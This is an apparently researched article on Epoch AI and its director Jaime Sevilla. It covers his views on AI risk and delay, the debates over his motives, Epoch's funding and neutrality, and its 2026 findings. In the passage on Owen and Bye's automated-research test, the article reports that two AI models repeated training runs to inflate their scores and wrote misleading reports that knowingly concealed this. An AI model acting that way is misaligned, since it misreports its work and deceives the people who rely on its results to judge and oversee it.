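In the discussion on X, Sevilla considered a hypothetical in which waiting 100 years would cut the risk of AI being ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%. He said he would refuse to wait, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. If the wait cut the risk by a factor of 100, he would "consider it seriously". He also said he did not think anyone faced this choice.

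The two offers differ by less than one percentage point of risk. Cutting the risk from 15% to 1%, a fifteenfold reduction, removes 14 points, while a hundredfold reduction to 0.15% removes 14.85. Someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes would refuse the first offer and accept the second only if they considered a century's delay as bad as 14 to 14.85 points of risk, which is unlikely given how narrow that range is. Sevilla was more likely thinking in ratios or just naming a large number, and he promised only to consider the second offer.

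Whether to wait a century for safer AI depends mostly on how much weight to give people who are not yet born. Almost nobody alive today would live to see AI arrive after that wait, so the risk at that point makes no difference to them. Waiting would only take away their chance of a good or bad outcome now. If the bad outcome is immediate death, which is harsher than Sevilla's "net bad", a person with 40 years left to live would lose 0.15 × 40 = 6 years on average by going ahead now. If a good outcome would add more than about seven years of life (6 / 0.85), going ahead is better for that person on average, even if waiting would remove the risk completely. Someone who counted only the living would therefore have no reason to prefer a hundredfold cut in risk to a fifteenfold one. Sevilla did prefer it, which suggests that he gives later generations some weight.

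Sevilla's answer would change if he gave future people enough weight. Suppose that 100 billion people will be born after the delay, and that each would benefit from a good outcome as much as a person alive now. The delay deprives at most the 8 billion people alive today of that benefit, but it preserves 14% of the later people's total benefit, equivalent to the benefit of 14 billion people. (This ignores people born during the wait, who would miss out too.) The delay is then worth it if a future person counts for more than 57% of a living one. The hundredfold cut lowers that threshold only to 54%. With a trillion future people, the threshold falls below 6%. Many people worried about existential risk expect far more future people than that and count them fully, so they find Sevilla's refusal very hard to accept.

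A century's delay is also the case most favourable to Sevilla, because nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended. When he wrote about his older relatives, he compared explosive growth in 10 years with explosive growth in 20. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay without the chance to benefit, not counting the ten years of benefits that everyone else would lose. Cutting the risk by 0.6 percentage points would make up for those deaths if 100 billion future people count as much as people alive today, or by 6 points if they count a tenth as much. A ten-year delay might not lower the risk at all, and one of Sevilla's defenders understood him to be unsure that a pause would help.

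One LessWrong critic went much further, arguing that supporting faster AI could not be justified even if the chance of doom were one in a million, unless people not yet born had almost no value. By the same arithmetic, that claim would require 600 trillion future people even for the ten-year delay. Neel Nanda asked whether the critic was assuming total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of future people. Nanda cares about the future but rejects moral views that treat present concerns as negligible. He seems right that the critic's conclusion depends on a strong moral theory. Sevilla still needs to defend his support for faster AI to anyone who gives future people substantial weight.

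### Whether existential risk motivates him

The same LessWrong thread turned into an argument about Sevilla's motives. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, thought Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce existential risk, though not as his only motive. He thought the two of them disagreed about facts and strategy, such as which dangers are most likely and how soon AI will arrive. He was much less sure that Mechanize's founders cared about existential risk.

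Habryka disagreed. He thought Sevilla saw his work as good mainly for other reasons and would not stop even if it slightly raised existential risk. He cited Sevilla's statement that he would not endanger his family and "the current generation" for a small reduction in the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term. Habryka also proposed a rule of thumb: assume that people are not motivated by reducing existential risk unless they directly claim to be.

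One commenter answered that a person can value two things and still give up a little of one for a lot of the other, just as few people would kill themselves to lower existential risk by one part in a million, and nobody concludes that they don't care about it. Another pointed out that Sevilla had also written in the original posts that such a decision should not be his alone. This commenter added that many people count gradual disempowerment as an existential risk, so Sevilla was worried about some forms of existential risk and not others. A third suggested that Sevilla thinks it's good for people to be well informed about something as important as AI, and has no more specific goal.

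The January comment nearly meets Habryka's test, since Sevilla wrote there that he had co-founded Epoch to get evidence and clarity about AI "and its risks" and that this still motivated him. Wanting to understand a risk is not quite the same as wanting to reduce it, though, and the third commenter's description probably fits him best. His work for the Spanish-speaking network is also evidence against the claim that he never cared, but it dates from before or during his turn towards scepticism. Habryka's view of what Sevilla would do was better supported. Sevilla would not have satisfied a donor who wanted existential risk to come first in every decision, and he had said so by January 2025.

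Several people thought Sevilla was being punished for his honesty. Even the critic who made the one-in-a-million argument felt bad about singling him out, called his openness noble, and guessed, without data, that for every organisation as transparent as Epoch at least three others only pretended to care. A better-founded worry is that directors who see a colleague attacked for listing his beliefs will be less inclined to list their own.

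### Whether he may put his family first

A forum user wrote that Sevilla had admitted supporting Mechanize for selfish reasons, but later withdrew the comment. Sevilla replied that wanting AI sooner for the people close to him was not the same as working at Epoch for selfish reasons. He said he'd had chances to join major AI companies but stayed at Epoch because he thought its work did the world more good. He was also frustrated at being expected to pretend he did not care most about the people he loved.

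Another user said that nobody wanted him to pretend, and that people were disappointed because effective altruists are supposed to give everyone's welfare equal weight. Jeff Kaufman, also a forum user, doubted that the principle went that far. He could not recall anyone in the movement advocating complete impartiality, and thought few members believed they should care about strangers as much as their own families.

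A user called Jason objected more narrowly that some jobs require impartiality from people who are free to be partial in their private lives. A politician, for example, should not give more weight to a law's effect on their own mother than to its effect on any other constituent. Jason thought that work on AI might carry a similar duty, because it can impose serious risks on people who never agreed to them. Another user, TFD, answered that nothing Epoch did could plausibly help Sevilla's relatives in particular, since they would gain only if AI went well for everyone alive. TFD added that nobody accuses a politician of corruption for wanting a better world for their children.

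Jason agreed about the relatives but not the conclusion. He argued that older people have more reason to gamble on fast progress, since they may not live to see slow progress, so a director thinking of his ageing parents might give their whole age group too much weight. A parent of small children might make the opposite mistake. TFD found this too clever, and thought Sevilla was wrong about AI but had not breached any duty.

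TFD is right that Sevilla's wish for AI to come soon is not an ordinary conflict of interest, of the kind he would have if his parents owned shares in OpenAI. But Jason identified a real way for it to affect Epoch's work. Although Sevilla does not set the pace of AI, he helps decide whether Epoch should publish something that may speed it up, and in January he had said that Epoch sometimes would. His wish makes the downside of speeding up AI look smaller to him. Critics could raise the point only because he had disclosed the wish, and it would apply equally to a director who felt the same way and kept quiet.

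### What he said about Epoch, and his later work

Sevilla said in April that his opinions were his own, not Epoch's. He wrote that Epoch's staff held a range of views, and he thought it needed that range to work out what would happen. He offered two forecasts as evidence that people could use Epoch's work without sharing his beliefs. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI outstrips humans within a few years, and *Situational Awareness* is Leopold Aschenbrenner's series of essays predicting something similar. Both rely heavily on Epoch's work, and Sevilla disagrees with both. They show that his scepticism had not made Epoch's data useless to people who expect the opposite. They are weaker evidence about how Epoch chooses what to study, where a director's opinions can have more influence.

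He still leads Epoch in 2026, now as chief executive. Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page lists articles he wrote or co-wrote on training AI over the internet (December 2025), whether AI companies can make a profit (January 2026) and whether demand for computing power is outrunning supply (May 2026). All three cover the economics and mechanics of AI, not its dangers. He does not seem to have published a revision of the April list, so there is no sign that he has moved from his figures of 15% and 2045. This is only weak evidence that he still holds them, because he has said he often changes his mind and finds it time-consuming to announce every change.

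## Whether Epoch can be relied on as a neutral source

If Epoch is neutral, Sevilla's opinions should matter little to people who use its figures, but "neutral" has at least three meanings in this dispute. It can mean that Epoch takes no side on government policy on AI, that its funders do not influence what it publishes, or that its findings are not biased towards what its staff hope is true. An organisation can be neutral in one sense but not another, and the evidence for each is different.

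### Taking no side

Epoch AI's *For press* describes the organisation as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit". Epoch AI states on its funding page that it does not lobby. It calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world, a question that divides its staff. It will point out what a policy would do. For example, if a government wanted to regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and add that a narrower rule needs a higher threshold. Legislators can use that estimate whether they want a wide rule or a narrow one.

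Staff may still give their own opinions, and Sevilla has said that he opposes export controls. Epoch's work on the subject does not obviously take his side. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch's economists considered the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though not proof of smuggling. The finding can be cited both by supporters of the controls who want better enforcement and by opponents who argue that chips get through anyway.

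None of this will reassure someone who thinks that speeding up AI is itself harmful. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), published seven weeks after the Mechanize announcement, Sevilla repeated his admission that Epoch's work may help to advance AI. Besides FrontierMath, he now named studies of what might hold back the growth of AI models, and research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and compute. He wrote that Epoch would continue with projects that advance or slow AI if their "primary purpose" was public understanding. Read literally, this rule puts no limit on side effects, so it would allow a project meant to inform the public even if it helped developers far more.

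In a comment on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, one donor gave money despite fearing that good information would make more people realise how important AI is and join the race to build it. The donor thought that most people who matter already know this, and that the leading developers know far more than Epoch can tell them. Showing companies that they are behind might push them to hurry, though it would also show the leader that it is ahead. The donor compared this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles.

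That is a fair defence of Epoch's charts and databases. It works less well for benchmarks and scaling research, which developers can use directly to build better models. Anyone who wants AI to slow down therefore has to judge Epoch's projects by their likely effects, and a promise of neutrality doesn't help with that. People who want AI to go faster could make the opposite complaint, since Epoch uses satellite images and permits to track data centres, and governments could use that data to regulate them.

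Sevilla pointed out that Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He also wrote that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left to create Mechanize, which is one more person than Mechanize announced as founders. He added that if people who leave want to make money from work they did at Epoch, Epoch might negotiate a deal "at a fair price". So Epoch would consider doing business with a company like Mechanize, though there is no sign that it has.

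### What companies and investors pay for

Epoch AI lists work for four of the companies whose models it compares. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and for two projects in 2026. Google DeepMind paid for a joint report, for model evaluations in 2025 and for the 2026 test of its mathematics system. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid for model evaluations in 2025. Anthropic paid for a "small pilot" of a benchmark in 2024. Other clients include the EU's AI Office, the British government, Bridgewater and the venture capital firm Sequoia.

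According to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*, clients on a retainer can get answers to questions from Epoch's staff within 24 hours to help with business decisions. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch also gives clients private reports but publishes the data it collects for them. This doesn't make the public data less accurate, but it means an investor can buy interpretation that other readers never see.

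Google DeepMind's contracts with Epoch show how hard it is to detect a client's influence. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) disclosed that DeepMind had commissioned *AI in 2030*, which examined possible obstacles to continued growth in AI and found that each could probably be overcome. Any company raising money to build larger models would welcome that conclusion, but it may also be correct, and Epoch might well have reached it without a client. DeepMind also commissioned a paper on how to combine scores from different benchmarks, which helped Epoch create its Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing AI models. Epoch launched the index independently, but DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, had paid for some of the groundwork.

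Epoch's main protection is editorial control. Before it accepts a project, it asks six questions about the possible partner, including whether Epoch will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It does not promise to refuse every project that fails one of them. Sevilla's list of June 2025 had the other five questions but not the one about editorial independence, so Epoch seems to have added it later. Epoch has also committed to disclosing any sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. Sevilla promised in June 2025 that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer companies equal access to them and tell every contributor who was paying. He admitted that Epoch had told only the FrontierMath contributors who asked.

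An older version of Epoch AI's funding page, probably from early 2025, gave much less detail. It listed six collaborations and had a short paragraph on conflicts of interest, which mentioned contracts with large AI companies. It had no questions and answers on lobbying, editorial control or the choice of partners. It also omitted Anthropic's 2024 pilot, perhaps because the pilot was small. Epoch has since lowered the threshold for naming donations from $100,000 to $70,000. The newer page is a real improvement, but it still omits the price of the contracts, which is its biggest remaining gap.

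On Manifund, a user called Meeri had already complained that Epoch was choosing not to mention industry money. Meeri quoted Epoch's fundraising text, which put Open Philanthropy's share of its funding at "roughly 75%" and attributed the rest to donors and "service agreements with collaborators". That last phrase covers OpenAI's payments, but a reader who didn't already know about them would be unlikely to guess so, and the complaint therefore seems justified even though the text was accurate.

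Meeri also asked whether the 75% was true. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, which puts the 2024 figure at about $7.4 million. Open Philanthropy's listed grants for the two years come to $12.7 million, or 72% of the total, so "roughly 75%" looks about right over both. But for 2024 alone the share is only 56%, and the other named donations that year were tiny. That leaves about $3.1 million for contracts and small gifts in the year Epoch built FrontierMath. For 2025 the same subtraction leaves only $0.35 million, which is little for 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Epoch may have spread its larger grants over several years, which would change both remainders, so these sums are a rough guide at best. (They do suggest that Epoch didn't count the disputed $4.1 million grant in 2025, the year in which Good Ventures places it, because the total has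 no room for it.)

Another Manifund user suggested that more donations would make Epoch less dependent on companies. Meeri doubted it, because Sevilla had said that Epoch planned to continue working with OpenAI. Meeri has been right so far. Donations to Epoch have grown enormously, but it still took on two more projects for OpenAI in 2026.

Epoch also holds shares in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. If AI grows quickly, the shares should rise just when Epoch thinks its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial stake in the success of an industry it reports on, and some of its readers and clients are investors. The conflict is probably small, since Epoch spent only $5 million in 2025 and is a nonprofit with no owners to collect the gains. Its funding page does not name the companies, give the size of the holdings or include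 a rule on trading shortly before Epoch publishes.

### The largest funder after Mechanize

Epoch lists five grants from Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, since March 2025:

| Date in Epoch's list | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
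| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The 2026 grants total about $26.1 million, roughly twice everything Open Philanthropy had given Epoch up to April 2024. The October grant alone is larger than all the funder's earlier general support combined.

The small grant of March 2025, made about two months after Epoch apologized over FrontierMath, was for work on that benchmark. According to the funder's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, Epoch was to hold a tournament for human mathematicians, to find out how well people do on some of the problems, and to check that the benchmark fully captured what models can do. Open Philanthropy evidently still thought the benchmark worth improving.

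The $8.5 million grant of April 2025 is weak evidence of how the funder reacted to Mechanize. The founders announced the company on 17 April, and a funder usually takes weeks or months to decide on a grant of that size, so Open Philanthropy may have decided before the news. The October 2026 grant is much better evidence. By then Coefficient Giving had had eighteen months to consider Mechanize and Sevilla's list of beliefs, and it gave Epoch more than four times what the organisation had spent in all of 2025.

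Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have explained why. The nearest thing to a reason is a testimonial that Epoch published in January 2026, by Luke Muehlhauser, who manages the funder's work on AI governance and policy. He wrote that its AI strategy depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives, and that it had often used numbers from Epoch's reports to update its own estimate. This matches what Sevilla said in January 2025 about why Open Philanthropy paid Epoch. The testimonial shows that the funder found Epoch's data useful, but not whether it minded the three founders' departures or thought Epoch more reliable after they left.

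Dependence on one donor is a problem for neutrality too. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly 98% of the donations that Epoch lists for 2026. Tom Davidson, who advised Epoch in 2022 while working for Open Philanthropy, was on Epoch's four-member board in January 2026, as was Sevilla. Someone who thinks the fear of AI is overblown could worry more about these ties than about OpenAI's contracts. Sevilla has said that he turned down topics the funder's staff suggested, which is reassuring, but he said it when the donations were much smaller.

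Epoch receives money from both AI companies and people who fear AI, but these influences don't cancel out on the important question of how fast AI is advancing. A company looking for investors and a grantmaker that wants the world to take AI seriously both benefit from evidence of fast progress, and Epoch's shares would probably benefit as well. It is therefore as important to check Epoch's findings for exaggeration of AI's progress as for favour to a particular company.

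### Which way its findings cut

Epoch's most awkward finding of 2026 for the AI companies came from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the human paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

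Both models also wrote misleading reports. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make lucky results look like improvements. Their records showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's report didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did not fully match it either.

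This finding was bad publicity for OpenAI, a client with two current projects at Epoch, and for Anthropic. Both companies say they are building automated AI researchers. The finding also goes against the general interest in making AI progress look fast, although Owen and Bye added that progress had been "exceptionally fast". But it fits the belief of Epoch's director, Sevilla, that AI will advance gradually, so it is better evidence of Epoch's independence from money than of its independence from its staff's own views.

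Others reached similar conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR had paid Epoch to develop a software benchmark in 2025, but it published first and had no obvious reason to protect Epoch. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* drew the conclusion in its title from two case studies. This agreement makes Owen and Bye's result more believable, which matters because they used just one human invention for comparison.

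The results on hacking were more favourable to Anthropic. In April 2026 the company had described its model Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, and sceptics suspected hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two or three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These estimates are highly uncertain, with 90% ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

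That supported the part of Anthropic's claim about exploiting weaknesses, but Epoch was unconvinced by the part about finding them. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic's programme for securing software had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, which had already been audited heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

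Epoch thus backed a company that had paid it for one small pilot over a much bigger client, and still rejected part of what that company said. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also calls the model a step up from earlier ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index in November. If payments bought good scores, OpenAI or Google would probably be at the top.

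### The choice of questions, and what outsiders can check

A few results like these can't rule out bias, partly because they could all be honest by chance. If Epoch tilted one finding in four towards a client, three findings picked at random would still all be honest 42% of the time (0.75³). A reader would need dozens of findings, and a way to tell which were tilted, before a clean record was good evidence against bias.

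The other reason is that Epoch's choice of studies could be slanted even if every finding is honest. Suppose half the studies Epoch could do would make AI progress look faster than people expect, and half would make it look slower. If Epoch mostly chose the first kind, a reader could check every number, find no mistakes and still come away with a wrong picture. This could happen without Sevilla and his colleagues intending it, because people who find AI progress exciting tend to think of questions about progress, and clients also propose questions.

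Epoch worked on a variety of topics in autumn 2026. Stewart's October summary covers falling AI prices, the revenue of Chinese AI companies, people's use of ChatGPT, and a test of whether models can spot mistakes in furniture assembly. Epoch's work has also moved closer to dangerous abilities since January 2025, when Sevilla said that its managers had decided not to work on measuring AI risk. Automated AI research is among the abilities that people worried about AI fear most. Bogaart and colleagues reported that, in another test, a model anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The decision Sevilla described no longer seems to hold in full, though Epoch still does much more work on economics, chips and general ability than on whether people can control AI.

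Outsiders can check much of this. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI publishes each model's score, usually with a range of uncertainty. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5, with a range of roughly 122 to 129, and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a range of 121 to 130, so the difference between them is not meaningful. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains a statistical change meant to give those ranges a better basis. The Mythos study has a long appendix on its sources and adjustments. One of the tests it uses contains 898 software flaws, but the test's makers thought an attacker could fully exploit only 60 to 70% of them, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch added that any ceiling from 50% up would give much the same result, which a sceptical reader could test using the published scores.

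Such checks are limited by the available data. Many of the scores in the Mythos study came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a reader can redo Epoch's calculation but not the tests behind it. Epoch also began publishing reviews of AI benchmarks in October 2026, although it sells benchmarks of its own. When it keeps a test secret to protect the answers, the public has to trust it. The errors in FrontierMath remained for about a year and a half, and hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could have looked for them.
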